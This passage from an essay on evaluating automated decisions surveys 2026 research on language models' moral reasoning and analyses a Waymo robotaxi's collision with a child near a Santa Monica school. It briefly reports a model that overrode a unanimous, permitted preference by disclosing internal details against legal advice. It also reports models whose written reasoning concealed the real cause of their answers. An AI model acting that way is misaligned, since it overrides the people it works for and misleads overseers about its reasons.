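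Legislatures have that authority because voters can remove their members and courts can review their laws. They are also slow, open to lobbying and tend to settle for wording everyone can accept. Britain gives each body roughly the task it does best. Parliament set the level of safety in 2024, researchers asked the public what the phrase meant to them, ministers drafted principles and consulted on them, and both Houses must approve the result.

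The process is weakest after the vote, when each manufacturer turns the careful and competent driver into numbers. Giving the modelled driver another quarter of a second to brake would excuse crashes that would otherwise count against the company. Such figures determine who bears the risk as much as anything in the Act, so a public authority should publish them, invite objections and approve them before manufacturers use them in cars.

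## Checking the reasons behind the decision

A driverless taxi can meet a publicly approved standard because of an error. Suppose it brakes as a child is about to step off the kerb. It may have braked because its cameras detected her, or because its software mistook a tree's shadow for a wall. In both cases, braking was the best option and the child is safe, but people disagree about whether the two decisions were equally good.

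### Whether a good decision needs good reasons

In 1785 Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who never overcharges inexperienced customers, because honesty is good for business. Kant thought the shopkeeper did what duty required but deserved no moral credit for it. In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), T. M. Scanlon similarly argues that whether an act is permissible usually depends on the reasons for and against it, not on the person's motives. On this view Jill, the doctor with three drugs to choose from, made the right decision when she gave John the safe one, even if she chose it because the manufacturer had paid for her holiday. That motive would still be a reason to think less of her and to check her next prescription.

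Some decisions seem wrong because of the reasons behind them. A landlord may be acting reasonably if he rejects an applicant because her income is too low, but not if he rejects her because of her race. The reason matters at least partly because it also affects how he treats other people. If he would have accepted a white applicant with the same income, the rejection is the result of an unfair policy. A judge can test a tenant-screening program in the same way, by checking whether it would accept a white applicant with the same income, without asking about intent.

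The reasons behind a decision matter more for judging the system's policy than for judging that one decision. A taxi that braked for a child because it detected a shadow may not brake for the next child on a cloudy day. To know whether to trust the taxi, people need to know its operative reasons, meaning the features of the situation that actually led it to act. The explanation that a system or its maker gives afterwards may leave out those reasons.

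### Performance and competence

Researchers who study language models similarly distinguish moral performance from moral competence. Moral performance is producing morally acceptable outputs, for whatever reason, while moral competence is the capacity to produce them because of the considerations that make them right. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, take these terms from a paper that Julia Haas and colleagues published in *Nature* the same year. Haas and colleagues also described the "facsimile problem", which is that nothing in a language model's design guarantees that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning the answer appears to contain.

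For example, a model might tell people to return lost wallets only because nearly every lost-wallet story in its training text ends that way. Its advice would be good in ordinary cases but bad if someone asked about a wallet that a thief had dropped while running from his victim. Haas and colleagues recommend testing models with questions like this one, designed to expose a model that only imitates good reasoning.

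Aaron Snoswell, Daniel Kilov and Seth Lazar also argue for looking beyond verdicts. *Position* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) reports their finding that when studies assess a model's justifications at all, they mostly check for inconsistencies and invented facts or ask people for ratings. None of this tests whether the reasoning supports the decision. Snoswell and his co-authors would break moral reasoning into steps and compare each step with expert standards. This can catch mistakes that cancel each other out. For example, a clinical system that overlooks a patient's penicillin allergy, but also wrongly records that the hospital has run out of penicillin, will still recommend a safe antibiotic.

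Kierans and colleagues separate two tasks that researchers often confuse. In the first, the model must predict what people think by estimating *P*(*j* | *q*, π), the probability of each judgement *j* about a moral question *q* in a population π. In the second, the model must apply a moral theory *T* to the question and produce a judgement, along with a justification that validly derives that judgement from the principles of *T* and the morally relevant features of the case.

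In the invented emergency, the taxi would have caused the least expected harm by mounting the pavement. If 70 per cent of British adults would object to that, a model that predicts this figure succeeds at the first task. To succeed at the second task using the theory of least expected harm, a model would have to add up the risks of each option and conclude that the taxi should mount the pavement. A model could do either task without being able to do the other.

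A questionnaire about values can show that a model treats harm as important, but not what the model would conclude. A utilitarian and a Kantian both care about harm, but they disagree about pushing the man off the bridge because the utilitarian adds up everyone's harm, while the Kantian refuses to use one person merely as a means to save others. Kierans and colleagues criticise a benchmark that is described as testing how a model applies principles but bases its scores on which moral concerns the model endorses.

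Even a valid derivation is limited evidence of competence, because a student can correctly work out the utilitarian answer in an exam without ever acting on it.

### Grading moral reasoning with rubrics

Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues published MoReBench in 2025 to grade moral reasoning as well as verdicts. According to Zhu and Lazar's *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), it has 1,000 dilemmas, half of them public, and professional philosophers wrote a rubric of 10 to 30 weighted criteria for each. The criteria cover whether an answer identifies the relevant considerations, reasons clearly, gives helpful guidance and avoids harmful advice. A language model grades each criterion as met or not met.

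An invented case shows roughly how the scoring works. A daughter learns her mother's diagnosis before her mother does and asks a model whether to tell her.

| Criterion | Weight | Did the answer do this? |
|---|---|---|
| Considers the mother's right to know about her own health | 3 | Yes |
| Considers the distress the news could cause | 2 | Yes |
| Suggests finding out how much the mother wants to know | 2 | No |
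| Gives a clear recommendation | 1 | Yes |
| Advises forging a letter from the hospital | −3 | No |

The answer scores 6 of the 8 available points, or 75 per cent. With the forged letter, it would have scored 3, or 38 per cent. Kierans and colleagues object to this sort of scoring because mentioning a consideration differs from using it. In this case, an answer could mention the mother's rights and her distress, then recommend telling her because Tuesday is convenient, and still score 75 per cent. They add that MoReBench adjusts scores for length, so a model can score higher by meeting the criteria briefly and leaving out its reasoning.

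Strong models scored only about 60 to 75 per cent on MoReBench. Zhu and Lazar object to treating this as a sign of poor moral reasoning, because the models wrote advice while the philosophers wrote rubrics. They asked models to write rubrics for 100 of the cases, and the same grader checked how much of each philosopher's rubric appeared in the model's.

| Model | Score for its open answers | Share of the human rubric that its own rubric captured |
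|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

The gap between the columns shows that a model can often identify considerations that it leaves out of its advice. This isn't always a fault, since a good doctor doesn't tell a patient everything a textbook would list. The small models' results suggest that listing considerations is fairly easy. LLaMA 3.1 8B captured more of the philosophers' rubrics than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, although its advice scored far lower. A long list of the things people usually raise about illness, honesty and family will cover most of what matters in the daughter's case, but it is harder to decide which of them matters most.

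Zhu and Lazar also blame the wording of the human criteria. MoReBench told its philosophers that each criterion should describe something most good answers would include, whatever their line of argument. For example, "considers the mother's distress" would be acceptable, but "honestly admits the distress and explains how it affects the choice of treatment" would be too specific. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 public criteria against this rule and proposed new wording for those that broke it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the proposals. Together they changed 44 per cent of the criteria. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

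Some of this rise was inevitable, since broader criteria are easier to meet. The changes are still fair where the original criteria broke the benchmark's own rule, although the two models that made them were among those whose scores rose. The revised test also separates models less clearly. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 89.0, less than three points behind the best. Nobody has graded people's open answers in the same way, so, as Zhu and Lazar point out, nobody knows whether a human would score higher or lower than 60 per cent.

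The original scores therefore made models look worse at moral analysis than they are. But all these tests gave the model a tidy description of a dilemma to analyse. When the booking agent is about to give a hotel a false budget, it has to identify the moral question without being prompted, and the considerations it could list have to affect what it does. People can list every reason not to drive after three drinks and still drive home. Zhu and Lazar accept that a model might write a good rubric and still fail in messier settings, and that their results don't settle whether it judges for the right sort of reasons.

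### Changing one detail at a time

If a system bases a decision on some feature of a case, changing that feature should sometimes change the decision, while changing an irrelevant detail should make no difference. Shaw and colleagues tested the effect of irrelevant details in 2026 by adding emotional passages unrelated to the case. Zhu and Lazar report that these passages shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in cases with little ambiguity.

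Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. They generated 1,000 short cases and asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of each, with and without distractions such as Shaw's passages, extra details and unrelated chat histories. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but the content of the lists stayed much the same.

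Both findings can be true because a model might identify the same considerations but weigh them differently. Suppose a landlord asks whether to evict a tenant who is ill and behind on the rent. The model may mention the illness and the unpaid rent whether or not the question follows a sad story about a dog, but advise eviction only when there is no story. Kilov and colleagues also used an automatic measure of similarity in meaning to compare the lists. Zhu and Lazar warn that such measures are poor at detecting moral differences, so the lists may have differed more than the scores suggest.

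Another check is whether a model's reasons match its choice. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including whether Heinz should steal a drug that could save his dying wife. A grading model sorted more than 600 responses into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. The top two stages accounted for 86 per cent of the responses, compared with about 20 per cent for people. In most models, the reasons and choices broadly matched. A few, such as GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, gave high-stage reasons for choices that Kasat and colleagues associated with lower stages.

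This mismatch is weaker evidence than a contradiction would be. Kohlberg classified people's reasons, and he thought that someone at any stage could defend or condemn the theft. A person may also keep a promise because of a universal principle, even though keeping promises is conventional. If a model generated an argument that life always outweighs property and then recommended that Heinz not steal, that would be much clearer evidence that its stated reasons did not determine its decision.

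### Choices that run in a circle

A decision maker who weighs wrongs against each other should be able to rank them. If wounding a bystander is worse than destroying a temple, and destroying the temple is worse than betraying a friend, then wounding the bystander is worse than betraying the friend. Choices that follow this pattern are transitive. If the decision maker instead treats betraying the friend as worse than wounding the bystander, no single ranking can explain all three choices.

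Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested five models for transitivity. They asked each model which of two wrongs was worse. Each wrong was described in one sentence and violated one of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness and care for people's bodies. The seven principles gave 21 pairs, and the researchers presented these at six levels of severity and in two orders, which made 12 sets of pairs for each model, or 60 in total. They didn't need to repeat the questions, because they could read the probability that the model gave to each answer.

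In 36 of the 60 sets, the more probable answer to each pair fitted a single ranking of the seven items. Coin tosses would do this in only about one set in 400. But when Wasson and colleagues required those answers to have a probability of at least 90 per cent for every pair, only 8 sets passed. They also tested a model in which choices come from a mixture of several rankings, and it fitted 13 sets.

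The order of the two descriptions should not matter, but reversing it changed the ranking, or the pattern of circular choices, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In those cases, the models were responding partly to the order. In one comparison, the reversal moved physical harm from the most serious wrong to the second least serious in the ranking produced by xAI's Grok.

Researchers often average over such variations, which can create a ranking that the model never followed. The hypothetical figures below give the probability that a model rates one wrong action as worse than another.

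| Presentation | A worse than B | B worse than C | A worse than C | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 90% | 90% | 20% | A circle |
| Reversed order | 40% | 40% | 90% | A circle in the opposite direction |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 55% | The ranking A, B, C |

Something similar happened with the real data. Four of the five models seemed to have nearly the same average ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad, but the average rankings matched none of the individual sets.

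The models had to answer without reasoning first, so they might do better if given time to reason. Passing the test wouldn't prove competence either, because a model that always called the longer description worse would produce a perfectly transitive ranking that had nothing to do with morality.

### Models that act

A model's actions in a simulated job are better evidence about its conduct than an essay it writes. *MoralityGym*, by Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026), scores agents only on what they do in 98 small simulated worlds modelled on the trolley problem. In one, a trolley will kill five people unless the agent diverts it towards three others or pushes one person into its path. The designers rank the norms that matter, and each norm has far more weight than all those below it.

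Suppose not pushing anyone has a weight of 200 and reducing deaths has a weight of 1. The score is (200 × *A* + *D*) / 201, where *A* is 1 if the agent pushes nobody and 0 otherwise, and *D* is the share of the five deaths that it avoids. Pushing scores 0.004, diverting the trolley 0.997 and doing nothing 0.995. The last two scores are almost the same even though diverting the trolley results in two fewer deaths than doing nothing. An agent that stayed away from people because of a programming error would also get an *A* of 1, so the score measures the agent's performance but not its competence.

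In *ABHBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether context changes decisions by having 12 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, play androids in scenes from the video game *Detroit: Become Human*. Three quarters of the models behaved significantly differently in the game, with its pictures and dialogue, than they did when given a text summary of the same dilemma. A judge shouldn't assume all these differences were mistakes, because the pictures and dialogue may have added relevant information.

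The same caution applies to a separate text-only test, in which GPT-4.1 always sacrificed an android to save a human but would shoot one to obtain information that could keep people safe only 5 per cent of the time. Many people would also distinguish choosing whom to save from killing somebody to get something, though Li and colleagues call such results inconsistent.

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, avoided some of this difficulty by controlling what changed between versions of a scene. They tested nine models in three simulated jobs. The agent had to decide whether to stop a chemical leak without its manager's approval in one job, whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer in another, and whether to answer a question about data or send the customer a link to the policy in the third. They wrote each scene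 in five ways without changing the facts, and raised the stakes in five steps. They also wrote versions in which everyone affected preferred the same option and everyone in authority permitted it.

A coherent policy should pass four checks, whatever moral principles it follows. Its decisions shouldn't depend on how a case is worded. They may change as the stakes rise, but they shouldn't switch back and forth. They shouldn't look random. When everyone prefers and permits the same option, the policy should choose it.

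No model passed every check in all three jobs. At one level of stakes, rewording the scene changed how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 took a particular action by 99 percentage points. Eight of the nine models had a gap of more than 50 points in at least one comparison. Each version ran 100 times, so chance can't explain gaps that large. Some of the other changes were sensible. For example, Claude recommended the more expensive plan less often as the price rose, falling from 96 per cent of the time to 2 per cent.

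The overall score is the fourth root of the four check scores multiplied together. Claude scored 0.81 for the data job, where it nearly always answered the customer's question. Kimi K2.6 scored 0.80 by usually doing the opposite and sending the link. These scores measure consistency, not whether the choice was right. They can also hide a serious fault. Claude scored only 0.43 for following the option that everyone preferred, which means it chose the other option in about 28 per cent of those trials. In some of them, it insisted on giving details from internal documents after the legal team had warned that they contained errors.

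Three scripted jobs can't establish how these models behave everywhere. Libert and colleagues also acknowledge that training models to raise the score could make them rigid. But if a paraphrase makes a model reverse its decision, the model has not acted on the moral considerations alone, since those stayed the same.

### Questioning a model about its argument

Henselmans and colleagues, the same three researchers, tested whether the same nine models could defend their verdicts on 200 ambiguous dilemmas. They didn't need to know the right answers, because they graded the defence. The method has four steps:

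1. A model reads a dilemma and gives a verdict. The researchers separate the reasoning that it produced beforehand from the justification that it presents to the reader.
2. A grading model identifies the pattern of argument in each text, using the philosopher Douglas Walton's catalogue of common patterns. Each pattern comes with critical questions, which the grader adapts to the dilemma.
3. The original model answers these questions.
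4. Two grading models score each answer on whether its claims are believable, whether they are relevant, and whether they give enough reason for the conclusion. They also score the defence as a whole.

For example, a model might advise the daughter to tell her mother the diagnosis so that her mother can choose her own treatment. In this argument, the reason for the action is that it achieves a goal that serves a value, here the mother's independence. The critical questions might be whether the mother could choose in some other way, and whether telling her would damage something more important. An answer about the honesty of doctors in general might be believable but hardly relevant. It would be relevant that the mother has always wanted to know a diagnosis like this, but that might not be enough if she had recently changed her mind.

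Most defences held up, but the graders gave the lowest mark on at least one measure in 18.2 per cent of assessments. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 accounted for about two thirds of these failures, with failure rates of 54.8 and 50.6 per cent, while GPT-5.4's rate was 1.0 per cent. Models usually failed by giving too little reason for their conclusions, and they rarely said anything irrelevant. The weak defences contained more words such as "might" and "perhaps". The graders found that a model had contradicted or abandoned its original argument in only 2.1 per cent of assessments.

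Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 also did the grading, but favouritism doesn't seem to explain the results. GPT-5.4 failed Claude's defences about as often as Claude did, and the two almost always agreed about GPT-5.4's defences. A better objection is that "perhaps" can be the honest answer to an ambiguous dilemma. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scores can't distinguish a justified qualification from an evasive one.

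They conclude that their results count against the strongest version of the facsimile problem, which holds that a process that only imitates moral reasoning would fail under questioning. A crude imitation would fail, but a model that has learned to write plausible arguments may also have learned to write plausible answers to standard objections. Since rewording could reverse these models' decisions in the simulated jobs, a model may be able to defend whichever verdict the wording happened to produce.

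In at least a fifth of the dilemmas, each model whose reasoning the researchers could examine used one pattern of argument before the verdict and another in its justification. Arguments from consequences rose from 8 per cent in the earlier reasoning to 16 per cent in the justifications, so somebody who read only the justifications would overestimate how much the models had reasoned about consequences. The earlier reasoning was also slightly easier to defend, though this may be partly because the researchers showed it to the model again before asking their questions.

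### Logs and explanations

Companies can record far more about a car's decision than a driver could remember, including what the cameras captured, how the software classified it, when a message arrived and when the car braked. Timing alone can sometimes rule out an explanation. If the taxi began to brake 0.3 seconds before the software first classified the child as a pedestrian, recognising a pedestrian wasn't the reason it braked. It may have braked for an unidentified object, which would still be a good reason.

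It is harder to prove that something in the log affected the decision. Suppose a delivery robot stops at a crossing and its software gives the explanation that it was letting a wheelchair user pass. The log confirms that its cameras detected her. Engineers could replay the recording both with her and with her removed. If the robot stops in 97 of 100 replays with her and 4 of 100 without her, her presence was very probably one of the reasons it stopped.

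Suppose a robot reports that it stopped because of a wheelchair user, and engineers rerun the scene in simulation without her. If the robot stops just as often, the explanation looks false, but she may have been one of two sufficient reasons. If the light was red, for example, the robot would have stopped anyway. The engineers should therefore also try a green light, with and without her. These tests depend on a realistic simulation, since editing her out clumsily could leave a shadow or a gap in the picture that affects the robot.

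The reasons behind a decision are easier to check in some systems than in others. In the aircraft program that chose between landing sites, the stored beliefs and the ranking of principles determined the choice, so an accurate log of them would contain the actual reasons for it. A trained network may have no explicit list of beliefs and principles to log. Researchers can trace some of the causes inside smaller language models, but Henselmans and colleagues judge that these methods can't yet confirm that a verdict rests on moral considerations.

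Evaluators can also read the reasoning that a language model writes before it answers, but this too may leave out the reasons that led to the answer. Henselmans and colleagues cite 2023 experiments in which Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced a bias into the questions, and models justified the biased answers in their reasoning without mentioning the bias. Kasat and colleagues cite similar findings about newer models that reason at length before answering. Outsiders often can't read the full reasoning. Henselmans and colleagues couldn't score GPT-5.4's because it was encrypted, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied only summaries.

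An investigator should treat a written explanation as a claim to test. If a booking agent writes that it chose a hotel for its quiet rooms, the investigator can rerun the search with the hotels listed in different orders. If the agent picks whichever hotel comes first and gives quiet rooms as the reason every time, it is choosing by position. The investigator can also change the original hotel's listing to describe its rooms as noisy and see whether the agent still books it.

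These tests are possible only if the company has kept the recording, the exact version of the software and the instructions the software was running under. Waymo could correct its original school-bus fault because it found that the cars had moved after calculating that they were blocking a priority vehicle. If a replay showed that the taxi at the kerb had braked for a shadow, braking would still have been the right decision, but the company would have a dangerous fault to fix.

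## Reaching a verdict: a robotaxi's collision with a child in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 on the morning of 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old girl who was crossing 24th Street in Santa Monica, California, near an elementary school. She fell, then walked to the pavement with minor injuries. Waymo says its car reacted better than an attentive person would have. NHTSA is asking whether the car should have been driving more cautiously before she appeared. The braking and the approach speed were separate decisions, so Waymo could be right about the car's reaction even if the car approached too fast.

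### What happened on 24th Street

The most detailed official account is the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), released on 3 March. The taxi had dropped off a passenger at a stop sign on Pearl Street, in front of the school. Now empty, it turned left into 24th Street and drove north. Five vehicles were queuing for the same junction in the opposite lane, to the taxi's left. The girl got out of the fifth by its right rear door, walked towards its front and crossed quickly behind a Chevrolet Suburban, a large SUV that stood between her and the approaching taxi. The taxi was doing 17 mph. It braked, hit her near its right headlight and stopped almost immediately. The day was clear and the road was dry.

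The posted limit at that spot was 25 mph, but the taxi, heading north, had left a 15 mph school zone only about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier.

The first reports were slightly different. NHTSA wrote in January that the child ran from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB, which had video from a school camera and from the taxi itself, describes a queue of cars at a stop sign. The difference matters because a driver should expect children to get out of cars queuing outside a school at drop-off time. Police said she crossed outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026).

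The NTSB confirms the 17 mph but gives no impact speed. The "under 6 mph" figure comes from Waymo. It fits the NTSB's remark that the taxi stopped almost immediately, since a car braking hard needs about half a metre to stop from 6 mph and nearly three metres from 14 mph.

The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of the collision. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* reports that investigators concluded the taxi "did not behave recklessly", but the NTSB's account contains no such conclusion. NHTSA's inquiry into the collision also still had no reported outcome in November, when The Straits Times covered the agency's separate query about school buses.

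### The conditions

A decision begins when the system first has information that should change what it does. The taxi's decision about approach speed began no later than when it turned into 24th Street and had the queue ahead of it. Its decision about braking began later, when the girl came into view. The judge therefore needs to state the conditions for each decision separately.

By then the robotaxi had plenty of information about the risk. It had just stopped in front of a school at drop-off time, and according to NHTSA, other children and a crossing guard were nearby. It probably couldn't see into the gaps between the queuing vehicles, but it could detect that its view was blocked. It could have stayed at 15 mph, slowed down further, or perhaps moved to the right within its lane. Once the girl was in front of it, braking was the only sensible option, because swerving left would have hit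 the queue and swerving right would have taken it the way she was running.

The speed limit was 25 mph, but California's basic speed law also forbids driving faster than is reasonable for the traffic and visibility, even below the posted limit. Waymo can't say that the situation was outside the taxi's operational design domain, because its own crash report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), records the taxi as inside it.

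NHTSA is also examining the taxi's decisions after the collision. In 2023 a robotaxi run by another company, Cruise, hit a woman in San Francisco and dragged her about six metres while pulling over. The Waymo taxi stopped in its lane. A remote worker in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the taxi to the kerb, where it waited for the police. Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the taxi's response was a mistake.

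### The braking

In a statement on 28 January, quoted in Education Week (2026), Waymo said the car detected the girl "as soon as they began to emerge from behind the stopped vehicle". It also said a "fully attentive human driver" in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph, an estimate from Waymo's own model of such a driver.

Some school physics shows how much quicker than a person the taxi would have to be. Let *u* be the approach speed, *a* the rate of braking, *d* the distance from the taxi to the girl's path when she appeared, and *t* the time before the brakes take hold. The car travels *ut* before it slows at all, which leaves *d* − *ut* for braking. Its speed *v* when it reaches her path is then given by

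*v*² = *u*² − 2*a*(*d* − *ut*)

Neither Waymo nor the NTSB has published *a*, *d* or *t*, so the values below are assumptions to illustrate the argument, and the result does not reconstruct the crash.

If both drivers brake at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, slowing from 17 mph to 6 takes 3.6 metres and slowing from 17 to 14 takes 1.3. A car at 17 mph covers the 2.3-metre difference in 0.3 seconds. On these assumptions, Waymo's claim implies that its car began to brake 0.3 seconds before an attentive person would have. With gentler braking, at 5 metres per second squared, the figure is about 0.4 seconds, and with harder braking, at 9, it is about 0.2.

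If the taxi responded in 0.2 seconds, it travelled 1.5 metres before it began to slow, so *d* was about 5.1 metres and the person in Waymo's comparison would have responded in 0.5 seconds, which is very quick for a human. Both response times could be longer, say 0.5 and 0.8 seconds, because Waymo's speeds determine only the difference between them. That difference is 0.3 seconds in both cases, a plausible advantage for a computer over a person who has to move a foot to the brake.

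The early braking may also have helped by giving the girl more time to cross the taxi's path. She came from the taxi's left and it hit her near its right headlight, so she had crossed most of its width. With the values above, the taxi reached her path 0.9 seconds after she appeared, and the person would have reached it after 0.7 seconds. If she was running at 3 metres a second, she covered another 60 centimetres in the extra 0.2 seconds. A car that braked later would have hit her more squarely and at a higher speed.

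Unless the recordings contradict Waymo's account, braking was a good decision. It was the best option left, and the taxi braked promptly. The verdict would be the same if the girl had broken her leg or crossed unharmed.

### The approach speed

The attentive driver in Waymo's model also arrives at 17 mph, so the model can't show whether that was a sensible speed. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman makes this his main objection to the model. He writes that a model of this kind measures how a driver responds once the child is visible and ignores whether the driver should have been more cautious before then. He considers a child appearing between vehicles at drop-off time an ordinary event that a careful driver prepares for. He adds in a footnote that it is hard to see how anyone could come out from behind an SUV other than "suddenly", the word Waymo used.

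Koopman similarly points out in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old drivers but much worse safety records. Avoiding situations that require fast reactions apparently matters more than reacting fast.

The table uses the same formula to compare approach speeds. It keeps braking at 7 metres per second squared and assumes the girl always appears 5.1 metres ahead.

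| Approach speed | Taxi, responding in 0.2 s | Attentive person, responding in 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | Hits her at 21 mph | Hits her at 25 mph, before braking |
| 17 mph | Hits her at 6 mph | Hits her at 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops after 4.6 m | Hits her at 10 mph |
| 12 mph | Stops after 3.1 m | Stops after 4.7 m |

A person driving at 12 mph would have missed the girl, even with much slower reactions than the taxi's. The same is true if both response times are 0.3 seconds longer, or if the braking is 5 or 9 metres per second squared.

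The taxi didn't need to slow down nearly so much. Over a given distance, steady braking reduces the square of a car's speed by the same amount, whatever its starting speed. The taxi braked from 17 mph to 6 mph, a reduction of 17² − 6² = 253. If it had approached at 15.9 mph (the square root of 253) or less and braked in the same way from the same distance, it would have stopped before it reached her. This calculation doesn't require knowing the braking rate or the response time, only assuming that they stay the same.

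This makes the 15 mph zone important. Assuming the limit was in force, the taxi either was breaking it when it left the zone, or left at 15 mph or less and then sped up alongside the queue. Its speed of 17 mph doesn't prove that it broke the limit. If it began to respond about 5 metres before the point of impact, it had 7 metres after leaving the zone to speed up from 15 mph to 17, which requires an acceleration of only 0.9 metres per second squared. In that case, it can be criticised for accelerating past a row of cars outside a school. Holding 15 mph for another 12 metres would have delayed it by about a fifth of a second.

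The fair test is whether 17 mph was too fast given the information available to the taxi before the girl appeared. It isn't enough that 15 mph would have been slow enough, because if she had stepped out a metre closer, a taxi doing 15 would have hit her too, and critics could have said the same about 13. Even with a response time of 0.2 seconds, the taxi needed 5.6 metres to stop from 17 mph, compared with 3.1 metres from 12 mph. At 12 mph it could have stopped in time for anyone who stepped out between 3.1 and 5.6 metres ahead, but at 17 mph it couldn't, and it couldn't detect which of the gaps ahead had a child in it.

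Waymo has a reasonable defence. Its car was 8 mph under the posted limit, and a person driving lawfully at 25 mph might have hit the girl without braking at all. Few people would have complained about a car passing a school at 17 mph if nobody had stepped out. But driving lawfully and driving no worse than most people are both lower standards than driving as a careful and competent driver would. Nobody seems to have data on whether such a driver would have gone slower on this street.

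Waymo now has a newer model, ReD ("Reference Driver"), which Waymo (2026) describes as "a careful, competent human driver benchmark for collision avoidance". This claim covers only collision avoidance, whereas a careful driver also tries to prevent situations that would require it. The preprint *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) compares the model with human behaviour in three situations: a car ahead brakes suddenly, an oncoming car cuts across, and a car from the right turns into the driver's lane. None involves a pedestrian hidden behind a vehicle. ReD may work for such cases, but somebody would have to test it on them before using it to judge this one.

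The fleet's record doesn't settle the matter either. Waymo's driverless cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four American cities, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which counted only crashes of the kind people usually report to the police. That is strong evidence that the cars generally drive well. But only a tiny part of their mileage can be past schools at drop-off time, so they could approach schools too fast and still have an excellent average.

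### What the principles require

The moral principles that conflicted over the cyclist in the road all support slowing down here. Suppose the queue was 35 metres long. Passing it at 12 mph instead of 17 takes about two seconds longer, and the taxi had no passenger to delay. If a child stepped out at the critical distance once in every 10,000 such journeys, slowing down would add about five hours of travel time in total and save one child from being hit. It therefore causes less expected harm. It also protects the child, who is by far the most vulnerable person on the street, without putting anyone else in much danger. A rule requiring it would be easy to justify to a driver held up behind the taxi for two seconds.

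A taxi would be safer at 8 mph than at 12, and safer still if it stopped, but the argument for slowing down gets weaker as speed falls. Each further reduction adds more time and takes less off the stopping distance. Slowing from 17 mph to 12 adds two seconds and takes off 2.5 metres, while slowing from 12 to 8 adds more than three seconds and takes off only 1.5 metres. Very slow cars also tempt other drivers to overtake, which is dangerous near children. The principles don't determine an exact speed, so the company should publish the one it uses and defend it.

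The girl crossed in the wrong place, and a driver's lawyer might argue that she had accepted some of the risk. That argument should count for very little when the pedestrian is nine. School zones have lower speed limits to protect children her age, and discounting their safety when they forget to use the crossing would defeat that purpose.

Koopman told Axios that a careful driver might have taken a different route. That criticism better fits a car that is just passing through, because this one's passenger had asked to go to the street in front of the school. Here, it applies to Waymo's decision to offer that stop at that hour. A company could let passengers out a block away during school drop-off, though this would be a nuisance for a parent with a small child or a teacher on crutches.

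### Why the taxi was doing 17 mph

Two policies could have produced that speed. The taxi might have slowed down because it recognised a school, children and a blocked view, which would be cautious, though perhaps not cautious enough. Or it might still have been speeding up towards 25 mph after the turn when it passed the queue at 17. In that case, a much worse collision would have been likely if the girl had got out of a car thirty metres up the road.

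The speed the software planned for the next few seconds would distinguish the two. Replaying the recording with the children, the crossing guard and the queue removed would help show whether any of them affected that speed.

NHTSA has asked for much of the necessary evidence. Its questions to the company, reprinted in a reply from Waymo, request:

- video from at least the last 30 seconds before contact
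- the paths the car planned and the movements it predicted for other road users, matched to the video
- a short explanation of the decisions that led to the collision
- an account of how Waymo maps school zones and determines their speed limits
- documents on how its cars detect children and groups of children
- the number of times each car has driven through a school zone or stopped in one for a passenger.

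The public version of the reply contains the questions but not the answers. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release the video, which would also show what the child was doing before she emerged.

These records would show what the taxi did and why, but not what a careful person would have done. To find that out fairly cheaply, researchers could use a camera on 24th Street to record how fast cars pass the queue on ordinary school mornings, and have a few driving examiners drive the same stretch without knowing the study's purpose. If the examiners slowed to 10 or 12 mph, Waymo's car was too fast, but if they drove past at 17, most of the case against it would no longer hold.

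### Recording the verdict

A verdict is more useful if someone who disagrees with it can see exactly where they disagree. The record should therefore include the claim, the conditions, the standard, the evidence, the best case against the claim, and the findings that would reverse it. The taxi's two main decisions need separate entries.

| | Braking | Approach speed |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Good decision | Probably too fast; provisional |
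| Conditions | Starts when the girl comes into view, a few metres ahead of a taxi doing 17 mph | Starts at the turn into 24th Street, with a school, children and a queue that blocks the view |
| Standard | Best option available on the evidence the taxi had | What a careful and competent driver would do, with allowance for the taxi's faster reactions |
| Evidence | The NTSB's account of the video; Waymo's figures for impact speed and for a human driver | The NTSB's location and speed; the end of the 15 mph zone; the small cost of slowing down |
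| Dissent | Waymo's model and its data are its own | 17 mph was well under the posted limit, and many people would have driven faster |
| What would reverse it | Video in which the girl is visible well before the taxi responds | Logs showing that the taxi had slowed for the school, and careful drivers who pass the queue at 17 mph or more |

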